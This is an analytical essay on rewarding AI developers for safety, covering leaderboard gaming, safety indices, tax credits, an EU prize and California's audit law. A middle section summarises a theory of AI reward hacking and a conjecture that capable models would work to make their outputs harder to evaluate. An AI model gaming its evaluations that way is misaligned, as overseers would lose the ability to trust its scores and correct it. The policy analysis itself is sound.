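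The experimental model did win its votes, so its score was real, but Meta gamed the leaderboard by using that score to promote a different model. It is unclear whether Meta used its 27 private tests to choose the experimental version. The episode also provides no evidence that Meta neglected safety work to climb the leaderboard, because nobody outside the company knows how its staff divided their time.

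The operators have since closed part of this gap. Since at least September 2025, LMArena has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. By April 2026, the site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, required developers that wanted a model on the leaderboard before its general release to confirm in writing that they would release the same model. If the released model differs, the site removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

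Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, and the written promise is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with Llama 4. A public body could adopt both rules cheaply by retesting a prize-winning model on new questions and paying only for the model that customers receive.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Willison complained that the operators' first reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide those that scored poorly. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. A developer that tests more versions can therefore learn more about what voters like,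 even if luck doesn't inflate its final score.

### Safety grades and what moved them

Several organisations rate safety itself rather than popularity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades twice a year. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded the companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

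| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Fails among the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | 5 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | 0 |

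The other five are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic came top with an average of 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. (The text accompanying the grades once gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just under the 2.3 needed.)

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's overall grade had risen from D to D+, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. Some of these changes may reflect two indicators that the institute added to the 35 it kept, on companies' response to serious incidents and on military use of their models. Both belong to the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. OpenAI may have lost as little as 0.02 points, so the new indicators could easily explain its lower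 grade. They are less likely to explain xAI's fall from at least 1.0 to 0.65, because its current harms score alone would have had to drop by more than two whole grades.

The panel's comments suggest that the broader coverage mattered. Companies with good results on safety benchmarks received lower grades because reviewers also found serious harms on their record. A grade can therefore fall because a new indicator reveals an existing problem, even if the company's conduct has not got worse.

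### Disclosure and safer conduct

Companies responded to the index most directly by disclosing information. Five answered the institute's questionnaire. Doing so is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company can improve its grade just by replying. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta and Google DeepMind have not, but they gave the institute details of their policies or published related material.

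This information is useful to outsiders, but a written policy alone does not protect employees. Reviewers found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They found similar gaps between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. The same limit applies to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023. A higher score means that developers have disclosed more, but readers need other evidence to tell whether they have also become safer.

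Five companies also published or updated longer safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, though it could also be a response to earlier grades. Reviewers noticed that Meta, the only company whose overall grade rose, had taken a different attitude to AI risk after a change of leadership. Neither improvement can be confidently attributed to the index.

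Developers' conduct got worse in some areas that the index graded. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If the grades put any pressure on these companies to keep their pledges, other pressures were stronger. A large cash prize might have had more effect, so this is only weak evidence about how developers would respond to payment.

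The leading three companies did best in information sharing and worst in existential safety. This may be because publishing a document takes less effort than solving a research problem, or because the panel set a higher standard for existential safety. None of the nine companies had run a trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Both would take more effort than describing what a company already does.

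The effect of a rating is hard to isolate when it covers most of the leading developers. Mistral, which the institute first graded in 2026, came last with 0.33 points. We would expect this if earlier grades had improved the other companies, but xAI and DeepSeek also failed, even though earlier editions had included them. Mistral may instead have cared less about these risks from the start.

The index also has a large gap in that it doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A company that moved money from security to something the panel could see might improve its grade.

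### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise without gaming or extra safety work, because newer models are better at tests in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this was true of popular safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores and gave each model a single capability score.

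They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so TruthfulQA gave results much like those of another capability test. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, the correlation was −67%, meaning more capable models tended to do worse.

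How a property is scored can matter as much as which property is chosen. Ren and colleagues compared two ways to score calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score averages the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the true answers. Among language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, because a model that gets more answers right usually has smaller gaps. The other measure checks whether, for example, a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Its correlation with accuracy was only 20%. A government that wanted models to admit uncertainty could easily choose the Brier score and end up paying for accuracy instead.

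Suppose the best models score 80% on a truthfulness test today and would reach 90% next year without any reward. A prize for reaching 90% then buys nothing. If the payer offers €1 million for each point above 80% and the winner reaches 95%, the bill is

15 × €1 million = €15 million

for five additional points, or €3 million each. Chile had the same problem when it subsidised plantations that landowners would have planted anyway.

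A high correlation doesn't prove that a reward would achieve nothing, since it only reflects existing models. A reward might still lead a developer to make its model more truthful than others of equal capability. A low correlation isn't enough to recommend a test either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a poor test might measure nothing useful.

A payer could reward only the amount by which a model beats the score expected from its capability. But a developer could then gain by making its model do badly on the capability tests, although it might not want customers to see those results. A simpler option is to reward a quality that tends to get worse as models become more capable, as sycophancy did in 2024, because an improvement is then more likely to have taken deliberate work.

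These correlations come from old models and may differ for current ones, but the worry behind them persists. In 2026, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of "safety-washing" by companies that promote their products as safer when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than the panel expected but received an overall grade of D-.

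### Narrowing inside a trained model

A developer can narrow the wider goal by choosing what its staff work on or what its models learn. Training often adjusts a model to score higher on some evaluation. A developer that wants an accuracy prize could produce a model that is more accurate but, for example, less willing to admit doubt. It could do this without moving any engineers off weapons testing, so the change would not appear in its staff records.

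Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. The result resembles the one from the Kenyan schools, where the rewarded score improved but little else did.

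Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a theory of the problem. "Reward hacking" means that an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They apply the multitask model with the developer as the payer and the AI model as the one that responds. The AI model divides a fixed amount of effort, such as computation, among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. It behaves as if each quality had the following weight:

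measured quality: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is how much the developer values the quality, and r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the model's behaviour.

Suppose the developer values accuracy and candour equally (w = 1 for each), the evaluation covers only accuracy (r = 1), and λ is 0.5. Accuracy then has a weight of 1 and candour a weight of 0.5. If the quality achieved rises with the square root of effort, 80% of the effort goes into accuracy and 20% into candour. The total value is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

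Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would under the best split, and that it gets less whenever the actual split and the best split both give some effort to every quality. Their proof assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve another. They argue, but don't prove, that such spillovers would reduce the distortion without removing it. In the Indian schools, better reading probably helped pupils with science, and training a model to reason well may similarly help it with many tasks.

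The proof also compares the model with an ideal one, whereas a test for narrowing would compare it with the same model trained without the reward. Training could improve every quality of a model and still leave the unmeasured ones below their ideal level. So even if the theorem is right, paying for accuracy might not make models less candid than they are now.

A second result concerns AI agents that use software tools. Each new tool can interact with the existing ones, so the number of things that can go wrong grows faster than the number of tools. With T tools, the number of qualities to check is at least

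T + α·T·(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If α is 0.2, ten tools give at least 19 qualities and 100 tools give at least 1,090. A developer that adds one check per tool would see its coverage fall from 53% to 9%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as tools multiply, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

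They also claim to have proved that the distortion keeps getting worse, but this doesn't follow from their first result. With the weights from the example above and many equally valuable qualities, the loss is about 5% at 53% coverage and only 3.3% at 9%. When the evaluation covers very little, the model has less measured work to favour. Low coverage is still a problem for the developer, who won't notice most failures.

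Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, a model would begin to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that, around this level, a more capable model could be worse for its developer. They give a partial argument for both conjectures and say that a full proof would need stronger assumptions. They report no experiments and leave tests of the theory to future work.

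Such tests should be easier to run on AI models than on companies. A researcher can train two copies of the same model, reward only one for accuracy, and then measure candour in both. The unrewarded copy is the comparison group that the British payment scheme and the safety ratings lacked. The test would show whether rewarding accuracy made the model less candid, but not whether the developer had also moved engineers to work on accuracy.

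## Existing and proposed payments for AI safety

Microsoft already pays its senior executives partly for security. In its 2025 financial year, it made security one of three categories of work it assesses when setting executives' annual cash bonuses, according to its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), which explains executive pay to shareholders. Together, the three categories decided 30% of the chief executive's bonus and 50% of the other top executives' bonuses. Revenue and profit decided the rest.

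The sums are small compared with the executives' total pay. Shares made up 83% of the chief executive's target pay, which leaves at most 17% for the cash bonus. The three categories therefore decided no more than

30% × 17% = 5.1%

of his target pay, and security was only part of that. For the other executives, the same calculation gives about 9% on average.

Security in this scheme means cybersecurity, so the bonus covers only one part of what a government wants from safe AI. It doesn't cover misleading answers or loss of control. The bonus also depends on an assessment of each executive's contribution, which is harder to game than a single number like BP's injury rate but easier to influence by impressing the assessors. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers worked on its most important security tasks. Microsoft had made this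 work a company-wide priority anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the bonus added. It also doesn't show whether the engineers came from other safety work.

Few American companies tie executives' pay to AI, and those that do mostly reward its use. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. Only 58 companies (2%) mentioned AI in their executives' incentives, and about seven of those (12%) had an explicit AI measure. Most of the 58 rewarded adopting AI, building skills or transforming the business. One industrial company dropped the environmental and social part of its bonus and tied about 5% of the bonus to the adoption and use of AI instead.

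A few companies reward executives for governing AI well, such as by setting rules for its use and managing the risks. But these companies use AI, and the risks they manage are mainly their own. Private companies don't file proxy statements, so the review can't show how private AI developers pay their managers.

### A European prize for safe AI

Rehse and Valet want the EU to pay developers directly. Their programme would set a series of milestones, each with a fixed reward for the first developer to reach it. Rewards would rise as the milestones became harder, and developers who missed one could compete for the next. Companies, universities and other institutions could enter, using any technical approach.

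The idea is based on how AI companies raise money. Investors put billions into larger models because "scaling laws" let developers predict roughly how much a model would improve with more data and computing power. Rehse and Valet hope that milestone payments will lead developers to find similarly predictable ways to make models safer.

A series of milestones partly solves the problem of developers stopping at the threshold. A developer that has won the prize for 90% accuracy can go on to compete for the 95% prize. However, only the first developer to reach a milestone wins its prize, so one that is far behind has little reason to try.

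Paying only the winner also affects how much the work that earns no reward suffers. Rehse and Valet want the reward to be large enough for a critical mass of developers to compete seriously. Suppose five developers each move ten engineers from weapons testing to fact-checking. The EU would get five attempts for the price of one prize, but weapons testing would lose 50 engineers. Entrants would also have a reason to hurry, because only the first to finish is paid. The Baker Panel had a similar worry about BP's payments for keeping maintenance on schedule.

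Rehse and Valet cite as precedents a promise to buy pneumococcal vaccines at a fixed price and a self-driving vehicle competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The vaccine comparison is flattering because a vaccine that works delivers most of what its payer wants, whereas factual accuracy is a small part of AI safety. The harms that worry Rehse and Valet include mass disinformation, access to details of biochemical weapons, and errors in healthcare and the courts. Better accuracy should help with the errors, but it could also make a model more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

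### How to set the size of the reward

The EU doesn't know how large a reward would persuade developers to compete, and developers have a reason to exaggerate the amount. Rehse and Valet propose a survey method called choice-matching to get honest answers. Developers register for the programme, and the EU asks a random selection of them for the smallest reward that would lead them to try to reach the milestone first. It also asks what they would pay for another useful good, such as the GPUs (specialised chips) used to train AI. Ideally, each developer surveyed would then have to buy the chips at the price named by another developer that gave a similar answer about the reward.

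For example, suppose developer A needs a reward of €10 million and values a batch of chips at €1 million, while developer B needs €30 million and values the same batch at €3 million. If A claims to need €30 million, the EU matches it with B. A then has to pay €3 million for chips it values at €1 million, so exaggerating costs it €2 million.

That penalty works only if it exceeds what A can gain from a larger prize. If A's answer raises the prize by €5 million and A has a 50% chance of winning, exaggerating is worth €2.5 million to A on average, so A should exaggerate unless the penalty is larger. One answer would hardly change the prize if there were thousands of respondents, but only a handful of companies build the leading models, so one answer could change it substantially.

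The method also gives developers a reason to understate what they need. If B claims to need only €10 million, the EU matches it with A, and B pays €1 million for chips it values at €3 million. B would avoid understating only if it feared that its answer would shrink the prize. Rehse and Valet, however, treat understating as the opposite of exaggerating and expect the chip price to discourage both.

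Rehse and Valet acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude, but think rough information is better than none. When in doubt, they would rather set rewards too high than too low. In ZEW's *Safe Generative AI*, a press release about the proposal, their co-author Johannes Walter says that "pragmatism should have priority over perfection". Setting rewards too high makes sense if overpaying wastes only money. But if rewarded and unrewarded safety work compete for the same engineers, a higher reward also draws more of them away from the unrewarded work.

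### Goodhart's law and "mission creep"

To deal with Goodhart's law, Rehse and Valet propose having a variety of challengers red-team models and others check the results. Because the challengers and checkers use different methods, a developer can't simply train its model on a known list of questions. This is a good answer to gaming and has much the same purpose as the Kenyan charity's second exam.

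However, red-teaming also makes a fixed milestone harder to define. The same model might score 95% this year and 90% next year because the challengers have improved. The EU would have to either keep some of the tests constant, which would make them easier to prepare for, or accept that a 95% milestone means something different each year. Red-teaming also does not address effort diversion.

Rehse and Valet also want to measure general performance, because a model that refuses to produce anything would be perfectly safe but useless. This protects against one form of narrowing, in which a developer makes its model more accurate but less useful. But in December 2024, a few months before the Llama 4 episode, they proposed relying partly on Chatbot Arena, which they considered difficult to game. Even a ranking that nobody has gamed only compares models with one another, so the EU couldn't use it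 to check whether a model has fallen below a fixed standard of usefulness.

Their advice about focus is a more basic problem. To avoid "mission creep", they would let the EU add secondary objectives only if these don't alter developers' incentives. Their examples are requiring entrants to be based in the EU or to publish their models openly, and their caution is reasonable in both cases. If an entry rule excludes most of the best developers, the prize may achieve nothing. Publishing a model openly could also make misuse easier, because outsiders can remove its safeguards.

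But the same advice would exclude many protections for other safety work. A condition that entrants keep up their weapons testing, or a second reward for security, is useful because it alters incentives. Such additions also make the programme harder to run and make it harder to give a clear promise. The EU would have to decide how much complexity to accept, and Rehse and Valet's rule would nearly always favour the simpler scheme. But they also suggest that a board of experts choose the safety measures, and the board could include several kinds of safety in the primary goal from the start.

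### Paying for research, purchases and prestige

Other proposals reward different things, and so have different weaknesses.

| Proposal | What earns the reward | What it leaves out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU milestone prize | Reaching a test result first | Other kinds of safety, including security | Effort diversion among all serious entrants |
| Tax credit for research | Spending in eight research areas | Whether the research works, and safety work that isn't research | Gaming by relabelling other work as safety research |
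| Tax credit for buyers | Sales of certified systems | Anything the certificate doesn't cover | Stopping at the threshold |
| Medal or public leaderboard | Visible achievements | Routine and confidential work | Diversion towards work that attracts attention |

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo for lawmakers from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, ranging from security and alignment to privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, with sensitive details removed. It would also have to publish a policy covering risk assessment, human oversight and its response to incidents. The memo recommends that the credit expire after ten years.

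This proposal covers far more of the wider goal than a prize for accuracy does. All eight areas earn the same rate, so a developer gets no extra tax benefit from moving researchers from alignment to security. It could still get one by moving people from routine work, such as testing each new model or guarding servers, to qualifying research.

The credit's value is less clear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer that earns $1 billion, spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million credit. An ordinary tax credit would cut the developer's tax bill by the full $10 million, but Haykel describes this one as $10 million of income on which the developer pays no tax. At the US federal rate of 21%, that would save only $2.1 million, about 5% of the research cost.

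The rule about increasing spending is supposed to stop the government from paying for research that developers would do anyway. In Haykel's example, though, the credit applies to all $40 million, not just the increase. A developer that spent $39 million the year before would earn the whole credit for spending $1 million more. The rule would also penalise uneven spending. Suppose two developers both start from $39 million and spend $150 million over the next three years:

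| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | $40m | $50m | $60m | $37.5m |
| Burst in year 2 | $40m | $60m | $50m | $25m |

The second developer gets nothing in year 3 because it spent less than in year 2. A developer that spends heavily to fix a serious danger would therefore find the next year's credit harder to earn. Basing the credit on spending above the average of several earlier years would reduce this problem.

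Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, supports a similar research credit. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares it with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed which research they funded. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases have since been approved. Arbel thinks a safety credit could similarly influence who gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

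Arbel considers the difficulty of separating safety research from work on capabilities the most serious objection. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a developer could game the credit simply by taking work it had already planned, such as making its model more reliable for customers, and describing it as safety research. Arbel's reply explains why the money may not add much to capabilities, but it doesn't show that the money would add much to safety. The audits he also recommends would catch some of this relabeling.

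Arbel's credit for buyers would reduce the price of certified AI, by 10% in his example. The certificate could cover a model's resistance to attack, its protection against misuse, how well people can understand its reasoning, and whether it is secretly deceptive. The credit would also give foreign developers a reason to qualify, as US subsidies for energy-efficient appliances did for foreign manufacturers.

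A price cut for buyers gives developers a much stronger incentive than a medal. If a developer sold $10 billion of certified AI to eligible buyers, the buyers would receive $1 billion in credits. But the amount depends on how much people use the system, and a developer that barely qualified would benefit as much per sale as one with a far safer model. Arbel suggests updating the requirements every six or twelve months, so developers couldn't keep qualifying for long by meeting the same threshold. Reliable tests for hidden deception would be much harder to write than tests for a refrigerator's energy efficiency.

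In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) combines rewards with penalties, including extra taxes and repayment of past tax benefits if a developer's AI endangers the public. Repayment could protect safety work the certificate doesn't cover, because a developer could lose the money over a harm that nobody had tested for. As with Transocean's bonuses, the deterrent would be weak if developers couldn't predict when the government would demand repayment.

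Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public leaderboard of solved safety problems. He argues that companies can't reliably fake prestige, but the example of Chatbot Arena suggests that they can gain it undeservedly, at least for a while. He models the medal on the Baldrige award for quality, which has no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by the US government estimated that the award's benefits were about 820 times its costs.

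He also cites a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. Members have to meet the programme's standards, so many were probably already safer than average before they joined. Injury rates are also a poor measure of disaster risk, as BP's experience shows.

### What California gives audited developers

California's SB 813 offers developers a possible advantage in court instead of money. The version analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) would have made them immune from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified the model. Another version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could try to disprove this.

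The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. Its text, published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to have an audit, and it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. Mondaq's legal analysis *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* finds the wording unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour.

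Suppose a developer faces a claim for $100 million and has a 30% chance of losing. Its expected cost is $30 million, so immunity would be worth that much. An audit that only lowered the chance of losing to 27% would be worth $3 million. A developer that expects few such claims might decide against an audit.

Immunity would have been a stronger reward but also a greater threat to the wider goal. Fear of lawsuits is one reason developers do unrewarded safety work, since a court can consider harms that no test covers. A developer whose certificate protected it from such lawsuits would have less reason to look for dangers the certificate doesn't cover. In the two-task model, this would reduce m2, the developer's own gain from unrewarded work. The signed law largely avoids this problem because it leaves most of the legal risk in place.

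The audits are narrower than the law's purpose might suggest. They assess the internal controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier 2026 version of the bill, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on 24 August removed the requirement for the state to develop such standards, a change that the software industry group BSA welcomed. A developer could therefore pass an audit while doing no more than the state already requires.

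California will also approve auditors, called independent verification organisations, that show expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers can pay the auditors, but the fee can't depend on the result. This removes one reason for leniency, though a developer could still choose the auditor whose methods suit it best.

Nobody can yet tell how developers will respond. An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for these auditors.

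### Whether a partial reward beats none

Supporters' best argument for these schemes is that developers underfund safety, so paying for part of it is better than paying for none, and regulation can protect the rest. This argument doesn't require a reward to cover every kind of safety. Arbel asks whether we would be better off with such measures than without them. Rehse and Valet similarly present their prize as an addition to the EU's existing bans and liability rules.

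Arbel and Haykel both cite OpenAI as evidence of underfunding. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on severe risks, but it disbanded the team within a year. Arbel says the team had received only 1% to 2%. The gap is striking, but one team's share doesn't measure all of a company's safety work, let alone the industry's.

Underfunding does strengthen the case for a partial reward. In the two-task example with k = 0.5 and m = 1, the payer gained if unpaid effort was worth less than twice as much per unit as paid effort. Now suppose the developer cares much less about safety, with m = 0.2. Without a reward it puts 0.13 into each task. With a reward of 0.5, paid effort rises to 0.70 and unpaid effort falls to zero, since it can't go lower. The payer now gains as long as unpaid effort is worth less than

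(0.70 − 0.13) / 0.13 ≈ 4.3

times as much as paid effort. There is less unpaid work to lose, so a reward is more likely to do good overall. But it also wipes out what little unpaid work there was. That could still be a bad bargain if the lost work included the only serious check on whether a model can evade human control.

The supporters' case is also stronger because a developer that wants the prize could move engineers from capabilities work without diverting its safety staff. Arbel's comparison with orphan drugs relies on this kind of shift.

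*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains in more detail why companies might underinvest in safety. In the paper's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Firms lose money when the AI model makes a harmful mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the provider and the firms can reduce these mistakes by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data helps every firm, but the provider has to bargain with each firm over fees, so it captures only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

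This supports the idea of subsidising the provider, but the subsidy doesn't always make the product safer. In Tsoy's model, the amount of useful safety data behind a firm's product is

k + n^ρ

where k is here the amount the firm collects, n is the amount the provider collects, and ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's data suits the firm's needs. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and each firm finds it worthwhile to reach a total of 100. If the provider collects 900 units, these count as 30, and the firm adds 70 of its own. A subsidy that covers 25% of the provider's costs, the rate proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would lead it to collect 1,600 units. These count as 40, so the firm cuts its own contribution to 60. The total is still 100.

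In this example, the subsidy makes safety cheaper to produce but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. It would look like a large success to anyone who evaluated only the provider. Total safety would rise if the subsidy went to the firms, or to a provider that already did so much that the firms added nothing. A prize or tax credit for AI developers could therefore achieve less than it appears to if their customers respond by doing less safety work.

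Tsoy's model covers frequent, lower-impact mistakes and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency may train a chatbot to give better advice, but the agency probably does nothing to stop it from helping someone make a weapon. Rewarding the developer could therefore add more safety against such misuse, because the agency would have no work of that kind to cut. The main model also treats safety as a single quantity, so it can't show whether paying for one kind of safety reduces another kind.

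Regulation performs better in the model. A minimum level of safety never reduces total investment and can raise it, though a very strict rule might drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI. A government could also set a minimum and subsidize the cost of meeting it. However, Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Chile's officials failed to enforce a rule that only required checking what was growing on the land, and judging how well a developer has tested for loss of control would be much harder.

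Arbel supports rewards partly because he thinks the United States has little appetite for binding rules. If he is right, Americans can't count on regulation to protect the safety work that rewards leave out. He argues that rewards could help create the standards that later rules would need, and that they wouldn't rule out other policies. But a government might cite a medal or a tax credit as proof that it had dealt with AI safety.

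The executive order that Newsom signed nine days after SB 813, which created California's voluntary scheme, also told officials to consider whether independent auditors should work inside the leading AI companies and whether the most advanced models should have a "kill switch" verified by the government. The officials' recommendations are due by 16 November 2026.
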